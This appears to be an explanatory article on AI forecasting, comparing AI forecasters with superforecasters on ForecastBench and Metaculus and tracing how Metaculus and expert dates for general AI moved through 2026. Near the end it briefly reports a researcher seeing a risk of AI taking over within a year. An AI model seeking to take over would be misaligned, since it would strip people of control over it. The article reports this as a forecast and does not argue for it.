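The column turned to AI forecasters in April 2023 with an edition subtitled "Can AIs Predict The Future? By Which We Mean The Past?", which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2023) also carried. Researchers can score a model's forecasts immediately by asking it about past events that happened after its training data ends. However, the outcomes may still appear in the training data or in results from a search engine attached to the model.

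In September 2024, FiveThirtyNine was introduced as a forecasting system that its creators called superhuman. They reported 87.7% accuracy on Metaculus questions, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. The comparison was unreliable because the system used a version of ChatGPT that supposedly had no information from after October 2023 but turned out to have information about an earthquake that November. On new questions from after that November, the system did substantially worse than the crowd.

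Alexander tested an AI forecaster for Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024). It gave a 35% chance that Próspera, a small charter city in Honduras, would have at least 1,000 people in 2027, and the same chance that it would have 100,000 in 2028. When he asked whether Biden would still be president in October 2025, its output was 55%, with reasoning based on Biden's age, although Biden was no longer running.

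Two years later the results are very different. AI systems are usually compared with superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on their predictions of future events. In October 2025 Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead by a modest margin. They also quoted Nate Silver's guess that AI would catch up in 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen's guess of one to two years.

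AI systems took about nine months to match superforecasters, if the benchmark is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. It uses one set of models to break up the question and search for news, and others to make forecasts and combine them.

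*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that by October superforecasters had scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models with no special tuning just over 61. Perfect foresight earns 100 on this scale and answering 50% every time earns 50, so all four groups were closer to guessing than to perfect foresight. Harford's examples fit the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier), which would make 68.9 a Brier score of about 0.097 and 62.8 about 0.138.

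The main weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, while the AI systems are answering newer questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty but admits that the adjustment gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, has a business interest in the answer. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 group also worked mostly alone and updated their predictions little, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise.

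Its more interesting objection is that systems may copy market prices. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and systems are given the market price. One earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus (2026) checked every entrant with enough settled market questions as of 11 August. Most of them, 442, did worse than the price they were given, and none reliably did better once Dominus allowed for the number of entrants tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. On these questions, then, humans and machines may be at parity partly because both can use the market price.

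Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison, because professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. It picks the ten best bots on one set of questions and tests them against ten professionals on another. The bot team's Peer score compares it only with the professional team, so zero means a tie. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20, meaning they typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25.

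*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports a summer score of −0.26, which is far from statistically significant. The professionals still took the top four places when everyone competed individually. A larger team didn't by itself help the bots, since a team of all 274 scored −12.

The Metaculus Cup, an open tournament of about fifty questions a season, is noisier. In spring 2026, humans came first and second, and a bot from the startup Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a superforecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. He now thought they were close, but he compared these tournaments to exhibition matches.

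In July, Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the best humans and bots were too close to separate, with bots perhaps slightly better in finance and humans at everything else. He had also met a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. A bot can make such gains without better judgment on any single question, because it can look for small mispricings in hundreds of markets a week. In November, Alexander wrote that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions. The Metaculus results are good evidence that AI forecasters equal top humans, but provide hardly any evidence that they beat them.

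AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, like the one on challenge trials, than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before Alexander's November post. The institute is now using Freeciv, a free strategy game, to study whether AI systems can predict the effects of a choice. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, which is impossible with real events such as a pandemic.

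In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Daniel Reeves expects AI to become only slightly better than the best human forecasters in the next couple of years. He argues that most things people want to predict are chaotic, like next month's weather. He and his colleagues once compared prediction markets with polls and very simple statistical models on American football, baseball and film revenues, and found the markets barely more accurate. If a match between two good teams is close to a coin flip, extra intelligence can't improve the forecast much.

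The ForecastBench scores suggest somewhat more room for skill than the sports examples do, since superforecasters beat ordinary people by six points. They don't show how much better than superforecasters a forecaster could be. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI will develop like a normal technology, predicted that it would never meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting. Alexander treats this prediction as a test of whether human ability is near the ceiling in other fields too. Reeves thinks forecasting is a bad test, because it could have a low ceiling even if AI far surpasses people at most other things. Alexander expects to have a good idea of the answer by mid-2027 and a decisive answer a year later.

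## What the column reported about the arrival of general AI

AI first took up a large part of the column in its second edition, on 8 February 2021. Astral Codex Ten opened that edition with the surprising 2016 news that AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, had beaten Fan Hui, a professional player of the board game Go. Before the news came out, Metaculus users gave a 30% chance that a program would beat a professional. Afterwards they gave 90%, a 21-fold increase in the odds. They stopped short of 100% because some doubted that the match was official enough to count.

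Alexander concluded that forecasting sites weren't magic, since their users had expected the win little more than anyone else had. But he liked having a record of how unlikely people thought the win was and when they changed their minds.

### Two questions about general AI

The same edition reported the 2036 median for weakly general AI. Forecasters gave about a 10% chance that it would arrive within a few years and another 10% that it would take more than a century. The question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), had opened on Metaculus that January. To settle it, one system has to pass four tests:

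- a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person, of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots
- at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as Winogrande, where the task is to work out what an ambiguous word refers to
- a score at the 75th percentile of students (600 in 2016) on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
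- learning the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone and exploring all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

According to The Decoder, an AI news site, a single system must have all the skills and be able to explain how it works. Developers therefore can't meet these terms by combining four specialised programs.

Metaculus has a separate, much stricter question on "general AI". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces its rules, which require a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send images and audio as well as text. The system must also assemble a complicated model car, do well on a wide range of academic subjects and solve programming problems on the first attempt. People often quote a date from one question as if it answered the other, although the two medians have sometimes been more than ten years apart.

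### The shorter-range forecasts of 2021

On one of the nearer-term questions in the February 2021 edition, forecasters gave about even odds that OpenAI's GPT language models would soon bring in $1 billion, and Alexander agreed. OpenAI was earning more than that a year by the end of 2023, mostly from ChatGPT, which didn't exist when the forecasters made their prediction. Even odds get a Brier score of 0.25.

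The crowd also gave a 35% chance that a book written by AI would become a bestseller before 2030. Alexander thought 20% was closer. The crowd will score 0.42 if it happens and 0.12 if it doesn't, while Alexander will score 0.64 or 0.04. Forecasters have since become more confident. In June 2026, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which collects predictions from Metaculus and Manifold, gave a 63% chance that AI-written books would reach the *New York Times* fiction list by about the start of 2031.

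Metaculus asked whether the world economy would double within four years (19% growth a year) before it first doubled within one year (100%). At the time, it was doubling about every 20 years (3.5%). A yes would mean that AI had changed the economy gradually enough for people to notice. Forecasters leaned towards yes, and their average for world output in 2050 was far above the $200 trillion that ordinary growth would produce. Alexander was sceptical because no earlier invention had caused such a break from the growth trend, and he noted that a few enormous guesses were pulling up the average.

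Growth has stayed near 3% a year, so nobody can score either forecast yet. A newer Metaculus question, which only 35 people had answered, had a median forecast of 7.4% annual growth five years after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence). At that rate the economy doubles in just under ten years, so the typical forecaster doesn't expect a four-year doubling that soon after AGI.

### The fall of April 2022

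The forecast date for weakly general AI drifted around the 2040s for about a year, then fell to 2033 within a week in April 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) called this the sharpest correction in the question's history, but warned against reading too much into it because the date had also been 2033 in 2020.

Forecasters had cut the expected wait for general AI from about 20 years to about 10, and Alexander pointed to three pieces of news that might explain it. OpenAI had shown DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and Google had announced PaLM, a large language model. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper argued that developers had been training their models inefficiently and could get better results from the same computing power. The size of the drop still puzzled Alexander, because none of this seemed bigger to him than GPT-3 or the first DALL-E, and he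 could think of four or five equally exciting advances in the past decade.

The median's fall from 2042 to 2033 is easier to understand given how spread out the forecast was. In February 2021, a quarter of the probability was spread over the 23 years after the median, or about one percentage point a year. If the forecast was still that flat in 2022, forecasters only had to raise the chance of arrival by 2033 from 40% to 50% to move the median that far, and three impressive results in two weeks could justify that increase.

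Alexander also worried about an information cascade, in which people adopt each other's beliefs without adding evidence. Early that month Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, had published a post on the forum Less Wrong about facing extinction with dignity. The post contained little new information about when general AI would arrive, but it frightened many readers, and Alexander admitted to some panic himself. Many of Metaculus's AI forecasters read Less Wrong, and an earlier debate there between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano had moved a related forecast by a few percent.

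The post and the three AI announcements all came out within about ten days, so one can't tell from the timing which of them moved the forecast. The forecast date kept getting earlier for the rest of the year, which is some evidence that the shift wasn't just a passing panic.

The figures below are medians, with the middle half of the forecast in brackets where it is known. Most of the 2022 figures for weakly general AI come from New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), a blog post whose author repeatedly added the latest forecast date. On 19 April the forecast moved from November to June 2032 in under three hours. The April figure for general AI comes from a comment under *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong 2023) gives the number of years forecast in March 2023. The later figures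 are from Metaculus.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2033 | |
| February 2021 | 2036 (2029–2059) | |
| Early 2022 | 2040s | |
| 18–21 April 2022 | 2033, then January 2032 | 2045 (2032–2067) |
| July 2022 | March 2029 | June 2036 |
| September 2022 | | July 2043 |
| December 2022 | October 2027 | |
| March 2023 | about mid-2025 | about 2033 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 (December 2025–May 2030) | |
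| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028–June 2045) |
| Mid to late 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026–November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028–October 2036) |

The March 2023 forecast of mid-2025 was too early. No system had met the terms by then, and in October 2025 weakly general AI was still forecast to be about two years away.

### Should forecasters have seen the changes coming?

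A predicted arrival date that keeps getting earlier seems to be a sign that forecasters are updating too slowly, like the coronavirus death estimate that crept up every day. A rational forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities he or she expects to hold later. If you say 40% today but are 90% sure that next year you will say at least 60%, your future forecasts will average at least 54%, so you should already be saying at least 54%.

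A good forecast can be more likely to go up than down, because only its average has to stay the same. Alexander had mistakenly thought the two directions must be equally likely, and in June 2022 Astral Codex Ten linked to a correction by Gregory Lewis. Suppose a forecaster at 60% has a three-in-four chance of hearing mildly good news, which would raise the forecast to 64%, and a one-in-four chance of hearing bad news, which would lower it to 48%. The forecast will probably rise, but the average is still 60%.

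Medians are even less constrained. A forecaster might think there is a 45% chance that AI arrives in 2030 and a 55% chance that it arrives in 2050, depending on whether some technique works. The median is 2050. When an experiment shows whether the technique works, the median will either stay at 2050 or drop to 2030, so it can't go up. The forecaster's reasoning is still sound, and the average date, 2041, is correct.

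A forecast date can also move later as time passes, even if no one has made a mistake. If an event is equally likely to happen at any moment and has even odds of happening within two years, then after a year without it, the median is still two years away. The forecasts for weakly general AI from 2023 to 2025 look rather like this.

Yudkowsky thought the Metaculus forecasters were making a mistake. After their forecast date moved closer in April, he wrote that someone who reasons slightly better than others spends their life watching them update in "excruciatingly predictable directions". He wondered whether asking Metaculus forecasters what their forecast would be in three years might produce a saner answer than the current forecast. In May, DeepMind announced Gato, a single model that could play Atari games, chat and control a robot arm. The forecast date moved closer again, and Yudkowsky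 said he hadn't changed his own view.

Jotto999 (2022) objected in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that Yudkowsky had published no forecasts that anyone could compare with the crowd's. A track record needs numerical probabilities, written down in advance, on enough clearly defined questions to rule out luck. Yudkowsky had said that naming years for the arrival of general AI was harmful, and that he feared his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions. His behaviour nevertheless suggested a median estimate well before 2050.

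Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the "AI 2027" project, partly defended Yudkowsky in the comments. Yudkowsky had never claimed to have a track record, and Kokotajlo thought he was right about Gato, since DeepMind had only combined components that were already public. But Kokotajlo also thought outsiders could reasonably trust Metaculus over either Yudkowsky or himself.

David Johnston, who was forecasting on the question, moved his date from 2034 to 2026 because Gato combined language and game-playing in one system. He had expected AI to be able to pass each test well before anybody bothered to combine the two.

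Another forecaster replied that Yudkowsky deserved little credit for expecting the date to fall, because it moved so much in both directions. They gave an 80% chance that the median date for general AI would fall by five years at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would rise by five. It did both, rising from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 in September, and later falling to March 2038.

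Yudkowsky was right about the direction in which both forecasts would move. About three years after his remark, the predicted date for weakly general AI was some six years earlier than it had been in April 2022, and the date for general AI was about twelve years earlier. This is better evidence than a temporary dip would be, but the check is rough because the two questions are closely related. He also never said how far the dates should move, so Jotto999 was right that nobody could score him.

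### A video game in the way

By early 2026, some people thought weakly general AI had almost arrived. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) summarised a February post by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who listed three of the four tests as passed. GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd test and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

That list is too generous, because it names three different models and the rules require a single system. GPT-3 scored only about 78% on Winogrande when OpenAI introduced it. GPT-4's SAT score was high enough, but a model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten SAT exams. Newer models may well pass all three tests, though the training-data condition would be hard to check for any of them. Both this question and the one on general AI were still open in mid or late 2026, when Metaculus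 showed the median of September 2027.

In 2018, a specialised program from OpenAI sometimes found all 24 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, but it needed far more than 100 hours of play. The difficulty is building a system that can learn the game within 100 hours and also pass the language and mathematics tests. AI companies have little commercial reason to demonstrate this, so the median forecast partly depends on when forecasters expect someone to try. Johnston had worried about this delay before Gato.

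The wording matters in other forecasts too. In October 2025, Metaculus users expected the first superintelligent AI about 33 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to their median date for weakly general AI, October 2027, gives July 2030, almost three years before their date for general AI. It's odd to expect superintelligence first, but not strictly contradictory, because medians don't simply add up and a superintelligence might not be able to build a model car. Only 332 people had answered the question about the gap, compared with about 1,800 for general AI.

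Alexander had found a clearer contradiction in January 2024. Metaculus users gave an 11% chance to a scenario called "Paperclipalypse", which he took to require human extinction before 2050, but on another question they gave only a 1.5% chance of extinction by 2100. He guessed that different people were answering the two questions. AI Digest's list for June 2026 has a smaller inconsistency of the same kind, giving an 80% chance of AGI before 2039 but a 78% chance before 2040.

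### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The latest expert forecasts of AGI differ widely, as do their definitions of it. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares several of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters, surveyed in April and May 2026, had a median forecast of 2050. For this panel, AGI means AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks for no more than five times the human cost. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicted AGI in 2027 but didn't define it, so it is unclear how anyone will score the prediction.

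Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI in 2024. Alexander is hardly a neutral reporter on the group's forecasts, since he co-wrote its "AI 2027" scenario, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praised Kokotajlo's record, especially a 2021 essay that read like a slightly garbled but reasonable history of the following four years.

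The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved a lot in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence in them.

A much bigger change came less than three months later. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a speedup by November had been less than 4%.

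All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They ran the old model many times and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. Those runs gave a median of February 2027 for the AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

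A forecaster who hears news that seemed 96% unlikely should make a large revision, so the jump isn't a mistake in itself. But it depends heavily on one estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. The group also doesn't know why its model was wrong, which is a reason to be careful with the model's dates.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026), who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, came to think that people were revising their views too quickly. METR measured progress in automating AI research. Expert ability in every field may also require data that AI companies can't easily collect, and METR's report has no evidence on that further step. This is a strong objection to the forecast for AI that beats experts at everything, but a weaker one to the forecast for automated AI researchers. Tadepalli's better argument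 against the second forecast is that extra computing power for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration.

Others moved in the same direction as the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Christiano, who had argued in the debate with Yudkowsky that progress would be more gradual, saw a risk of AI taking over within 6 to 12 months.

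Recent progress has been closer to the earlier forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts were closer but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.
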